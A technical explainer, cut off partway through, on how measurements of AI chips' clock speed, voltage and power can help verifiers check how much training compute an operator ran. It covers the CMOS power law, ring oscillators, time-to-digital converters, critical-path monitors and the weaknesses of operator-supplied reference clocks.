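# Measuring the speed and power of AI chips to verify how they are used

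## What clock speed, voltage and power say about computing work

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic they need. In data centres these are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a body of data. Researchers and regulators use the number of additions and multiplications in a training run as a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and some rules depend on that number. The EU's AI Act, for example, adds obligations above 10²⁵ operations. Enforcing such a rule requires finding out how much computing a set of chips did. Clock speed (the rate at which a chip steps through its work), voltage and power draw can all help to estimate this, and instruments can measure all three.

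The *operator* owns or runs the chips and may have reason to misreport what the chips did. The *verifier* is an outside party, such as a regulator, auditor or treaty body, that checks the operator's account.

A data-centre GPU already reports its clock speed, power draw and utilisation through the vendor's tools (NVML, for NVIDIA's chips). Reading these figures would be easy, but the operator administers the machines on which the tools run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham argue in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the operator also controls the silicon that produces utilisation counters and on-chip clock readings, and that trusting these readings would require tamper-resistant read-out paths and signed monitoring firmware that do not yet exist.

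Current regulation still relies on self-reporting. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets companies choose their own method of estimating training compute, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. This is workable if companies are honest, but a company that wants to stay under a threshold could underreport its compute.

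### From clock cycles to operations

A chip's logic advances in steps, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second. The most arithmetic it can do in a second follows directly:

peak operations per second = operations per cycle × clock frequency

Take the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. According to NVIDIA (2020), in the article that introduced the chip, it has 108 processor blocks, and each block can complete 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, so it counts as two operations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* gives the top ("boost") clock as 1,410 MHz, or 1.41 billion cycles per second. Then:

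108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.12 × 10¹⁴

This is the 312 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA publishes, and it applies to only one number format. The same chip peaks at 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, a 32-fold difference, so a figure for operations per second means little without the number format.

To get from a rate to a total, the Commission's guidelines multiply four quantities:

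total operations = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developers of an image model reported 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. With a rounded peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10²³ operations.

The 50% utilisation figure is the least certain part of this estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%, because parts of the chip spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Over that range, the same 200,000 GPU-hours correspond to between 4.3 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²³ operations. An inspector could count the chips and find the peak rate on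 the data sheet, but the utilisation figure comes from the operator's logs.

Real programs also run below the peak. Tom's Hardware noted at the launch that the A100 might not hold its boost clock under heavy load. Kimpson and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications on A100s, which is about the most favourable work for such a chip, and reached 246.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 79% of the published figure. In their main set of measurements, the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. Even 1,335 MHz would allow 295 trillion operations per second, so a slower clock can explain at most about a quarter of the shortfall.

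The computing work in a training run can also be estimated without data from the chips. For many large language models, the total is close to six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing this estimate with the chip-based one. The comparison catches careless errors, but a dishonest operator could falsify both estimates because the operator supplies the inputs to both.

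A legal count of operations can also differ from a physical one. The Commission's count, for example, excludes the recomputing of intermediate results that a training program discarded to save memory, but the chip still executes those operations and uses energy on them. A verifier who measures the hardware can therefore get a higher total than an honest operator reports, and has to allow for the difference before making any accusation.

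### The power law

Digital chips consist of transistor circuits, in a technology known as CMOS, that charge and discharge tiny capacitances whenever a signal changes. Their power draw follows a standard law:

P = αCV²f + P_static

- P is the chip's power in watts.
- α, the activity factor, is the fraction of the circuitry that switches in a given cycle, between 0 and 1. It depends on the program and on the data.
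- C is the total capacitance of the logic.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency.
- P_static is the power that flows whether or not the chip computes anything, chiefly leakage through the transistors. Kimpson and colleagues also put idle circuitry and cooling here.

Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage because the energy needed to charge a capacitance is too. It is also proportional to the frequency, which sets how many times per second the charging can happen.

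Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a fast clock needs a high voltage. Chips therefore adjust the two together as load and limits change, which is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that users can usually request a clock frequency but cannot set the voltage directly. Without intervention, the automatic control seeks the highest clock that the power and temperature limits allow. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes two ways to influence this control on NVIDIA's chips. The operator can lock the clock of the computing cores, or cap the power of the whole board and let the driver choose the clock. The power cap has no effect on a workload too light to reach it.

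*Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) lists clock speeds from 0.21 to 1.41 GHz for the A100. By the formula above, the chip's peak throughput ranges from 46 to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the clock speed. Newer chips reach higher clock speeds, and *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports observed peaks of 1.980 GHz on NVIDIA's H100 and 2.062 GHz on its GB200.

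If voltage rose in proportion to frequency, switching power would grow with the cube of the clock frequency. Afzal and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran molecular simulations and a stress test on four NVIDIA chip models, with the clocks locked at a series of frequencies. Power rose linearly up to a certain frequency and more steeply above it. They attribute the departure from the cube law to leakage, a minimum supply voltage and the chips' built-in power management. Repeated runs mostly agreed to within 5%, so the relation is dependable for a known program. However, the frequency at which power began to rise more steeply varied between programs, so a verifier who does not know the program cannot convert watts directly into a clock speed.

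### What one operation costs

The power law leads to a result that matters a good deal for verification. Suppose a chip completes n operations per cycle, so that it runs n × f operations per second. Dividing the switching power by that rate gives the energy per operation:

αCV²f ÷ (n × f) = αCV² ÷ n

At a fixed voltage, the switching energy per operation does not depend on clock frequency. A chip that runs twice as fast draws twice the switching power but finishes the same work in half the time.

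The energy per operation still depends on voltage, and under DVFS a higher clock speed usually brings a higher voltage. Faster operations therefore tend to use more energy, but only because of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this effect is a factor of about 1.5, because DVFS moves the supply by roughly 10% either side of 1 volt and (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² is about 1.5. They based this estimate on device physics and could not measure the effect, because the computing cluster they used did not let them lock the clock speed.

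At low clock speeds, however, a chip uses more static energy per operation, because it draws static power for as long as the job lasts. *GreenLLM* (2025) shows both effects on an A100 processing prompts for a language model with 14 billion parameters. The energy for the job fell sharply as the clock rose from 400 MHz towards 1 GHz, flattened out, and rose again above 1.1 to 1.2 GHz. Because the curve is U-shaped, the job can use the same amount of energy at a slow clock speed as at a fast one.

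The remaining terms, α, C and n, vary far more than the voltage because they depend on the number format and the data. In the A100 experiments of Kimpson and colleagues, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible, while the clock speed barely changed. Two hundred joules could therefore represent about 10 trillion operations or 250 trillion, so an operator could hide undeclared computing even when the power reading is accurate. The all-zero case is extreme, since multiplying zeros achieves nothing, but the operator chooses the format and the data, and a power meter doesn't record either.

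### Four claims about a chip

Measurements of speed and power can support or undermine four distinct claims:

1. what speed the chip can reach;
2. what speed it is running at now;
3. how many operations it ran over some period;
4. what kind of work those operations were, for instance training a model, answering users' requests with a finished one (inference), or something unrelated to AI.

A chip's maximum clock speed, its current clock speed and the amount of computing it does are three different things. A data sheet gives the maximum, which for an A100 is 1.41 GHz even if someone has locked the chip at 0.21 GHz. A clock reading shows the current speed but is little guide to how much the chip is computing, because the clock keeps running when the arithmetic units are idle. In one experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, a card that computed for about three seconds in ten and idled for the rest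 still had a median clock speed of 1,275 MHz, 90% of its maximum.

The fourth claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a trillion multiply-adds are the same arithmetic in training as in inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists rerunning the work, having inspectors read the code, and classifying the activity from high-level chip measurements as possible methods. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that changes in power over time could help here, because they may reflect the repeating pattern of training steps. Their own question is how much computing ran, which depends only on total energy.

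### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Measurements rarely give an exact count of operations, and whether an inexact count is useful depends on the rule. If the rule caps training compute, the verifier needs an upper bound to show that the chips ran no more than a given number of operations. If an operator says that its chips were busy all month with permitted work, the verifier needs a lower bound on that work, because chip time shown to be filled by permitted work could not have been used for anything else.

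The crudest upper bound on computing work needs no sensor. It assumes 100% utilisation and multiplies the chips' peak speed by their number and the time available. A thousand A100s cannot run more than about 8 × 10²³ 16-bit operations in 30 days. This bound is safe but loose, because real training reaches 20% to 60% of peak, and it doubles if the operator could have used 8-bit integers. It also assumes that the verifier knows about all thousand chips. A trustworthy record of clock speed would tighten the bound, because a chip held at half its top frequency has half the peak speed.

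An energy reading also gives an upper bound on how much computing a chip did, since hidden operations can only add to the energy used. *Proof-of-useful-work* schemes, in which the output itself demonstrates that a certain amount of computing went into it, give a lower bound. They show that the declared work ran, but not whether anything else ran alongside it. A timed computing task gives a lower bound on the chip's speed. A correct answer returned in time shows that the chip can run at least that fast, but a slow answer is much weaker evidence of its limit, because the operator may have turned the clock down.

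*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the two kinds of bound. A verifier first confirms the declared work, for example by re-running parts of it on trusted machines, and then uses sensors outside the chips to check whether that work accounts for all the computing that took place.

### Three places to measure

The evidence can come from a circuit on the chip, a task the chip has to run, or a meter outside the chip. The operator can influence a different part of each.

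Baker and colleagues say that features built into a chip give the greatest transparency into how it is used. The vendor designs a built-in measuring circuit, so the verifier has to trust the vendor or inspect the design. The operator then holds the finished chip, runs the software around it and passes on the reading. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its own state, is meant to protect that last step. NVIDIA's H100 has a version of it that relies on keys the manufacturer fuses into the chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the technique still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that operators could probably modify insecure chips to get round such controls, in which case inspectors would have to know where the chips are and monitor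 them.

In a timed task, the verifier picks the problem and measures how long the answer takes. The operator owns the machine and decides which hardware does the work, at what clock speed, and what else runs on it at the same time.

The verifier can own a meter outside the chip, such as one on the power cable. Its reading never passes through the operator's silicon or software, and engineers could add it to existing data centres. But the operator still controls the workload, data, number formats, clocks and idle states, so even an accurate reading can fit many different accounts of what the chip did. A meter on the power feed also picks up power that is lost in conversion or used for cooling rather than arithmetic. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip approaches until both have undergone much more engineering and adversarial testing.

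The three places could help one another most with clock speed. A power meter does not measure it, but a verifier who knew the clock speed could look up the voltage in the chip's voltage-frequency table, removing one unknown from the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues name three ways to get the clock speed: signed clock readings from the chip, a facility-wide policy of locked clocks, or an antenna beside the rack that picks up the clock's radio emissions. They consider none of these deployable today.

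## Circuits on the chip that measure delay

A logic gate takes a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to respond when its input changes. This gate delay limits the chip's speed, because a signal has to pass through a series of gates before the next tick of the clock. The delay varies with supply voltage and temperature, and from chip to chip because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. Chipmakers put small circuits on their chips to measure the delay, mostly to save power or track down faults. A verifier could use readings from the same circuits as evidence of a chip's speed and voltage.

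The gates can usually keep up with a faster clock than the one they run on, because manufacturers leave a safety margin. An operator who slows the clock without lowering the voltage widens this margin, because the gates stay about as fast as before.

The clock's actual frequency is easier to measure than how fast the gates could run, which requires other circuits. A counter on the chip counts clock edges (ticks) for a known length of time, so a 1.41 GHz clock gives 1,410 edges in a microsecond. The counter needs a second clock of known frequency, called the reference, to measure that time. Fojtik, Keller and colleagues used such counters on an experimental machine-learning chip from NVIDIA and reported a precision of roughly 0.1% in *A Fine-Grained GALS SoC with Pausible Adaptive Clocking in 16 nm FinFET*.

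### Ring oscillators

An inverter is the simplest logic gate. It outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters. Because the number is odd, the loop has no stable state: a signal that travels once around comes back inverted, so every gate has to switch again. After two trips each gate is back where it began. One full oscillation therefore takes 2N gate delays, where N is the number of inverters, and the frequency is

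f = 1 ÷ (2 × N × gate delay)

In a ring of 31 inverters, each with a gate delay of 5 picoseconds, a signal takes 155 picoseconds to go around once. A full oscillation takes two trips, or 310 picoseconds, so the ring runs at 3.23 GHz and its counter reaches about 3,226 in one microsecond. An error of one count is only 0.03%. A longer window would make the reading more precise but would average out short events. For example, if the gates slowed by 8% for 50 nanoseconds, the count over a full microsecond would drop by only 0.4%.

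Ring oscillators are small and need no analogue parts, so engineers can scatter them around a chip. In *A software controlled voltage tuning system using multi-purpose ring oscillators*, Kerrison and Eder (2015) used a commercial XMOS embedded processor with four rings in each core. Software switches on a ring's counter for a set time and then reads the count. Kerrison and Eder used these readings to find a lower safe voltage for each chip, which cut its dynamic power by up to 25% without slowing it down.

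Engineers can also build rings on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture. *SoK* (2020), a survey of security on shared FPGAs, describes the usual design, in which an AND gate lets a control signal start and stop the ring.

### From delay to voltage

To switch, a gate has to move an amount of charge proportional to the supply voltage V. The current that moves the charge depends on how far V exceeds the transistor's threshold voltage, V_t, below which it barely conducts. A common approximation, the alpha-power law, makes the current proportional to V − V_t raised to some power, often about 1.3 for short modern transistors. Dividing charge by current gives the delay:

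gate delay ∝ V ÷ (V − V_t)^1.3

Suppose V_t is 0.3 volts and the supply falls from 0.75 to 0.70 volts. The right-hand side rises from 2.12 to 2.30, so the gate delay increases by almost 9%, from 5 to 5.44 picoseconds. The ring in the example slows to 2.97 GHz, and its count in a microsecond falls by 8%, from 3,226 to about 2,966.

The same calculation can be reversed to convert a count into a voltage. In theory this is very precise, since each count corresponds to about 0.2 millivolts. But several other things can also change the delay, and the conversion only works if they have stayed the same.

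Temperature also affects a delay sensor's reading. *Active Management of Timing Guardband to Save Energy in POWER7* (Lefurgy, Drake and colleagues, 2011) reports that, on IBM's POWER7 server processor, a voltage change of 17 millivolts moved the sensor's reading as far as a temperature change of 8.6 °C. At that rate, warming the chip by 25 °C would have the same effect on the reading as a voltage drop of about 50 millivolts. Kerrison and Eder note that heat can also speed gates up instead of slowing them down, depending on the size of the transistors.

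Ageing slows gates too, and *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (2024) describes ring oscillators that engineers have used to track it. Radiation can also slow gates. In *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip*, Khwaira, Lounis and colleagues (2026) exposed a chip for a particle detector at CERN to X-rays for 25 days at −10 °C, and the gate delay in its ring oscillators rose by as much as 40%. The supply voltage rose by 40 millivolts during the test, which made the gates faster and hid part of the damage. The researchers had measured the voltage separately and knew from earlier tests how it affected the delay, so they could correct for it, and the corrected increase was 48%. Data-centre chips don't face radiation like this, but a change in temperature could similarly hide a change in voltage.

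Manufacturing differences also affect how fast these circuits run. Fojtik and colleagues compared ring-type clock circuits on 36 copies of their NVIDIA test chip at the same settings. At the lowest voltage, the plotted frequencies range from 6.3% below the average to 5.8% above it. Their text gives the variation as ±12.1%, which appears to be the full width of that range. Differences within a single chip were typically 1–2%. So if a verifier had no earlier reading from the same chip, a ring 8% slower than a typical one might mean a lower voltage or just a slow chip.

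More sensors can separate some of these causes. IBM placed a temperature sensor next to each of the POWER7's delay sensors. *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) describes a sensor with five rings of 7 to 31 inverters, whose combined readings give a signature of the chip's condition. Separating the effects of manufacturing, voltage and temperature in that signature requires calibration under each set of conditions, which the designers still have to do on real silicon.

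The voltage at the gates falls when a chip works harder, so even a correct voltage reading can have more than one explanation. Lefurgy and colleagues calculate that a 75-ampere swing in current, which is possible on a modern server processor, changes the voltage by 37.5 to 112.5 millivolts because of the power supply's design alone. The 50-millivolt drop in the example could therefore come from a lower voltage setting or a heavier job.

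### Time-to-digital converters

A ring oscillator averages over many oscillations, whereas a time-to-digital converter can take a reading in a single clock cycle. On one clock edge, it sends a signal into a long chain of gates. On the next edge, latches (one-bit memories) along the chain record how far the signal has travelled:

gates passed = clock period ÷ gate delay

At 4 GHz the clock period is 250 picoseconds, so the signal passes 50 gates with a delay of 5 picoseconds each. If a voltage drop slows the gates to 5.44 picoseconds, it passes only 46. It would also pass 46 if the gate delay stayed at 5 picoseconds and the clock period shrank to 230. The converter measures the ratio of clock period to gate delay, so a single reading cannot show which of them changed.

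*On-chip Timing Uncertainty Measurements on IBM Microprocessors* (Franch, Restle and colleagues, 2007) points out this limit in the team's own converter, Skitter. IBM built Skitter into several production processors, including those of the Xbox 360 console. It has a chain of 129 inverters, each with a nominal delay of 5 to 8 picoseconds. In one mode, it records every position at which it has captured the signal, so engineers can leave a program running overnight and then read off the extremes.

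The IBM engineers calibrated Skitter in two steps. First, they sent a clock signal of known period down the chain of inverters while the processor was nearly idle. They divided the period by the number of inverters between two clock edges to get the delay of one inverter, and repeated this at every voltage of interest because the delay changes with voltage. Then they varied the supply voltage in steps of 100 millivolts and recorded how far the edge moved, so that they could later convert a shift in position into millivolts. This conversion is valid only once they have established that voltage, rather than an irregular clock, causes most of the movement.

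Time-to-digital converters also work on FPGAs, where the wiring for fast addition makes a convenient chain. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) gives the spacing between measuring points as 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the FPGA, and finds such sensors suitable for measuring voltage changes that last about one clock cycle. The analogue voltage monitor that comes with one common family of FPGAs is much slower, taking 200,000 samples per second, or one every five microseconds, according to *SoK*. A chip running at 1.41 GHz goes through about 7,000 cycles in that time.

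A delay chain's sensitivity to voltage makes it useful for measuring voltage but adds error when it is used to measure time. Bourdeauducq (2013), in *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs*, calibrated his converter at start-up and then used a ring oscillator to correct for later changes in voltage and temperature, which brought the typical error down to 26 picoseconds. *Low Power 16-channel Wave Union TDC in a Radiation Tolerant FPGA* (2024) recommends holding the FPGA's main supply to within 1 millivolt during a measurement for the best accuracy. Clock measurements are much noisier on a data-centre chip whose supply voltage moves by tens of millivolts as its work changes.

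Some designs only raise an alarm when the voltage drops. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) describes a detector that compares two delay lines, one on the normal supply and one on a supply that the experimenters control. The detector caught a very large drop, from 1.4 to 1.0 volts, but it malfunctioned when the normal supply was at 1.2 volts. The designers suspect a timing flaw that they could not fully explain.

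### Critical-path monitors

A processor's top clock speed depends on its critical path, the chain of gates and wires that takes longest to deliver its result. If the clock period is shorter than the delay along that path, the processor stores a wrong value. Slack is the time left in each cycle after the result arrives. A critical-path monitor estimates slack while the chip runs, using either a copy of the critical path or detectors on the real one.

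IBM's POWER7 measures delay on copies of its circuit paths. Each of its eight cores has five monitors, and each monitor sends a signal through artificial paths made of inverters, switches and wire, because these components respond differently to changes in conditions. A 12-position detector, similar to a short time-to-digital converter, records how far the signal gets before the next clock edge. Engineers calibrate each monitor by running a demanding program and adjusting an extra delay until the signal reaches the middle of the detector. After that, movement towards position 0 means the core is losing slack. On average, one position corresponds to a change of 17 millivolts, 48 MHz of clock frequency (about 1.2% at the chip's usual top speed) or 8.6 °C.

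Lefurgy and colleagues tested the monitors by fixing the clock speed and lowering the voltage in small steps under a heavy workload. The chip failed at 206 millivolts below its normal voltage, when the monitor had reached position 0. When the monitors were then allowed to control the clock, the chip slowed down as the voltage fell and was still working at 312 millivolts below normal. The control loop can cut the clock speed by up to 7% in about five nanoseconds. A voltage dip on this chip takes about 50 nanoseconds to develop, and the voltage regulator needs microseconds to respond.

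A chip with an adaptive clock like this one has no single fixed clock speed, because the frequency can shift by several percent within nanoseconds. The NVIDIA test chip divided its logic into 19 regions, each with its own clock that speeds up and slows down with the local voltage. An instantaneous reading from one region is therefore a poor measure of the whole chip's speed. To estimate how much computing a chip could have done, a verifier would want the total number of cycles over a long period from every region that does arithmetic.

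Circuits can also monitor the real paths instead of a copy. Li, He and colleagues (2022), in *TICA*, did this on a bitcoin-mining chip that tolerates slightly late signals. They fitted detectors to 288 of its 49,152 latches and counted how often signals arrived late. Late arrivals are more frequent when there is less slack, so they could infer the slack from the count with an error of 1–3%. The detectors and control circuits added 1.4% to the chip's area. The method is slower than a replica because a dependable count took about 5,000 clock cycles when the chip was running without errors.

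A detector on a real slow path can't measure delay when a program doesn't use that path, because no signal passes the detector. EEJournal's *speed sensors in chips* (2014) describes a design that avoids this problem by adding an adjustable replica. At power-up, the chip runs a test pattern through the real paths and uses the results to set the replica's delay for normal operation. Li and colleagues had less reason to worry about idle paths than the designer of a general-purpose chip, because Bitcoin mining repeats the same calculation.

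Commercial suppliers now offer monitors for data-centre processors. *Scaling GenAI Infrastructure with proteanTecs and Arm's Neoverse CSS* (Meunier and Paz, 2025) describes adding 200 of them to an Arm server core, which increases cell area by 0.14%. This is marketing material from the two companies involved, and it gives no figure for how accurately the monitors measure slack, but it suggests that the extra area would not be the main obstacle to putting them on AI chips.

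### Raising the clock until errors appear

The most direct way to find a chip's maximum speed is to run it faster and faster until it makes mistakes. In an at-speed path-delay test, one clock edge launches a known signal into a path and the next edge captures the result. The tester compares the captured value with the correct one, then repeats the test with a slightly shorter clock period. If the path works at 2.0 GHz (500 picoseconds) and fails at 2.1 GHz (476 picoseconds), its delay lies between those two periods. A tester can also raise the clock speed while the chip runs a whole program that checks its own answers, which gives the chip's maximum speed for that program.

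*Evaluating the effects of reducing voltage margins for energy-efficient operation of MPSoCs* (2022) applied the method to GAP8, a small embedded processor, running a satellite communication program. Errors and crashes appeared only at 2 to 2.5 times the clock frequency that the manufacturer's safety margin allows. The experimenters could not measure the voltage inside the chip, so they used the highest error-free frequency to confirm that the voltage had changed. A small low-power processor is a poor guide to how far a data-centre GPU can run above its rated clock. Still, the result matters for the crude upper bound based on peak speed, because that bound holds only if the operator cannot run the chip above the data-sheet clock.

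Engineers can also hold the clock steady and lower the voltage until the chip fails. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports the voltage margins of four commercial graphics cards. In the paper, simulated GPU voltage noise had a correlation of 0.9 with the minimum working voltages measured on real hardware, which is good evidence that this noise largely determines the voltage at which a GPU starts to fail.

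The measured speed depends heavily on which program the tester runs. When IBM's engineers switched the Xbox 360 processor from ordinary test programs to its built-in self-test, its maximum speed came out significantly lower. Measurements from the Skitter circuit showed that the self-test caused a sudden jump in current, and the supply voltage swung by more than 200 millivolts, which slowed the gates. A test can also miss the slowest path. In *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar*, Ashmanskas, Botte and colleagues (2026) traced failures in another CERN detector chip to marginal timing around its memory. Three digital tests exposed the problem, but 14 others, some quite complex, showed nothing unusual.

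The CERN case also shows how much the result depends on voltage. On one wafer from a bad batch, only 2% of the chips passed at 1.20 volts, but the failing tests mostly passed when the team raised the supply to 1.50 volts. As with a timed task, a verifier therefore learns more from a pass than from a failure, because a failure may only reflect the test's voltage and temperature, which the operator can normally influence.

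The test also interrupts the chip's work, so it suits inspections better than continuous monitoring, but it is useful for checking the monitors. *All-Digital Circuit-Level Dynamic Variation Monitor for Silicon Debug and Adaptive Clock Control* describes a monitor on a 45 nm microprocessor that combines an adjustable replica path with a time-to-digital converter. To validate the monitor, the engineers created a brief voltage dip at a chosen cycle of a test program and measured the chip's maximum speed. They repeated this more than a thousand times, with the dip at a different cycle each time.

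### How good the readings are

The published figures describe different kinds of precision, so they are not directly comparable, but they give an idea of what each design can do.

| Source | Circuit and chip | Resolution or error | Time for a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fojtik and colleagues | Clock-edge counter, 16 nm test chip | About 0.1% of frequency | Length of the counting window |
| Franch and colleagues | Time-to-digital converter, IBM processors | One inverter delay, 5–8 picoseconds | One clock cycle |
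| Bourdeauducq | Time-to-digital converter, FPGA | 26 picoseconds (root mean square) | One event |
| Lefurgy and colleagues | Critical-path monitor, POWER7 | 17 millivolts per position | One clock cycle |
| Li and colleagues | Detectors on real paths, 28 nm bitcoin miner | 1–3% error in slack | About 5,000 cycles |

IBM improved on the POWER7 monitor in the next version of the processor. *Single-cycle, pulse-shaped critical path monitor in the POWER7+ microprocessor* (Drake, Floyd and colleagues, 2013) reports a sensitivity of 10 millivolts per position and calibration to within 2% of the clock period. The monitor on the 45 nm microprocessor had a resolution error of less than 1%.

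Resolution of this order would help with energy estimates. At a supply of about 1 volt, an error of 17 millivolts is 1.7%. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the error in energy per operation would be about 3.4%. By comparison, Kimpson and colleagues had to allow a factor of 1.5 for not knowing the voltage. But a reading is this accurate only if the verifier also knows the temperature and has calibration data for that particular chip. Knowing the voltage would not reduce the much larger uncertainty from number formats and data.

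None of the measurements in the table comes from a commercial data-centre GPU. In every case, the people taking the readings controlled the chip and wanted accurate results, and a verifier can't assume that either condition will hold.

### Who supplies the reference clock

A clock counter really measures a ratio. It counts the edges of the chip's clock during a fixed number of reference cycles, and then assumes that the reference has its nominal frequency:

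reported frequency = (edges counted ÷ reference cycles) × nominal reference frequency

If a chip runs at 1.41 GHz and the reference runs at 100 MHz, the counter reaches 1,410,000 in 100,000 reference cycles, or one millisecond, and reports the right frequency. If the reference actually runs at 110 MHz, the same 100,000 cycles take only 0.91 milliseconds, so the counter reaches about 1,282,000 and the chip appears to run at 1.28 GHz. An operator who supplies the reference can therefore make the reading wrong even if the counter works perfectly.

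The problem is harder to notice when the chip's clock comes from the same reference. Processors often generate their fast clock with a phase-locked loop, a circuit that multiplies the frequency of a slower one. If it multiplies a 100 MHz reference by 14.1, the counter will always count 14.1 edges per reference cycle. If the reference rose to 110 MHz, the chip would run 10% faster, at 1.55 GHz, but the counter would still read 1.41 GHz.

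This matters for GPUs because they derive their clocks from signals generated outside the chip. *Lightning* (2021) lists two sources for NVIDIA's GPUs: a 100 MHz signal that arrives over the PCIe connection to the rest of the computer, and a crystal on the circuit board, usually at 27 MHz. Comparing the two could reveal that one is running at the wrong frequency, but the operator holds the hardware that produces both.

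Measurements of gate delay can have the same weakness. Yamazaki's *PVTMonitorSuite* presents an open design for a test chip. Several of the chip's measurements need an external clock of exactly 50 MHz, because the formulas that convert counts into nanoseconds assume that each clock cycle lasts 20 nanoseconds. If the clock ran 10% fast, every delay calculated from it would come out 10% too long.

A ring oscillator sits inside the silicon, where the operator can't easily replace it, but Kerrison and Eder call it unsuitable on its own as a stable clock source. A drop of 50 millivolts slows the ring in the earlier example by 8%, and identical rings on different copies of NVIDIA's test chip differed by up to 12%. A quartz crystal stays within a small fraction of 1%.

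Besides drifting, a ring used as the reference slows down when the voltage drops. A chip that lowers its clock frequency usually lowers its voltage as well, so the clock and the ring slow down together, and the ratio between them changes less than the clock does. If the chip's clock itself comes from a ring-type circuit, as on the NVIDIA test chip, the ratio might hardly change at all.

A ring could still provide a rough check on an external reference. If the reference ran 10% fast, the ring's count would fall by about 9%, and a verifier with trustworthy voltage and temperature readings would see that neither explained the fall. A discrepancy of 1% would probably go unnoticed. A time-to-digital converter offers a similar check, because it compares the clock period with the gate delay and needs no external clock once calibrated. But calibration requires a clock of known period, so it would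 have to happen before the operator received the chip, and the result would still drift with temperature, voltage and age.

A verifier could also time the count with its own clock instead of relying on the operator's reference. It would read a cycle counter on the chip, wait, and read it again. If communication delays made the start and end times uncertain by a total of 10 milliseconds, the error over 100 seconds would be 0.01%, well below the 0.1% precision of the counters on NVIDIA's test chip. This method gives only an average frequency, and the verifier would still have to make sure that nobody altered the counter's readings before they arrived.

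## How accuracy changes on smaller process nodes

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, after a length such as 7 nm or 3 nm, which once described part of the transistor but is now mostly a label. Most of the accuracy figures given so far come from chips made on processes of 16 nm or larger, but the A100 uses a 7 nm process and newer AI chips use smaller ones. Delay sensors on newer nodes are faster and smaller, but their transistors run at lower voltages and can differ more from one another, so the readings need more correction.

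### Faster gates and smaller sensors

A simple time-to-digital converter can't resolve anything shorter than one gate delay, so faster gates give finer readings. Electronic Design's *Ring-Oscillator Process Monitors for Wafer-Level CMOS Screening* reports that rings of three or seven inverters can exceed 20 GHz on advanced nodes. A seven-inverter ring at 20 GHz has a gate delay of 3.6 picoseconds, compared with 5 to 8 picoseconds in IBM's Skitter. On a 1.41 GHz clock, a 3.6-picosecond delay is 0.5% of the clock period, and a 5-picosecond delay is 0.7%.

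Standard test equipment can't count at 20 GHz, so the chip first divides the frequency. In Electronic Design's example, a 32 GHz ring oscillator divided by 64 gives 500 MHz. A one-microsecond window then contains 500 counts instead of 32,000, so an error of one count rises to 0.2% of the total. Counting over a longer window restores the precision.

Smaller sensors can also sit closer to a chip's hot spots. Lien, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *A 0.65V 900µm² BEoL RC-Based Temperature Sensor with ±1°C Inaccuracy* that the error in a hot spot's measured temperature depends on the sensor's accuracy and its distance from the heat. A thousand of their 900-square-micrometre sensors would cover about 0.1% of an 800-square-millimetre chip. *A 700 µm² ring oscillator based thermal sensor* (2022) describes a smaller sensor on a 16 nm process that takes a reading in 6.9 microseconds.

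Each on-chip temperature sensor measures only one spot. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) lists sparse coverage and dependence on placement among the main limitations of these sensors. In chips with several layers of silicon, they may give only indirect evidence about the buried layers.

### Mismatch, wires and low voltage

Two neighbouring transistors with the same design never come out identical. Their threshold voltages differ at random, and a standard rule relates the size of the difference to the transistor's dimensions:

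σ = A ÷ √(width × length)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference and A is a constant for the manufacturing process. Halving both dimensions doubles the mismatch if A stays the same. Newer transistor designs have lowered A, which offsets part of this increase.

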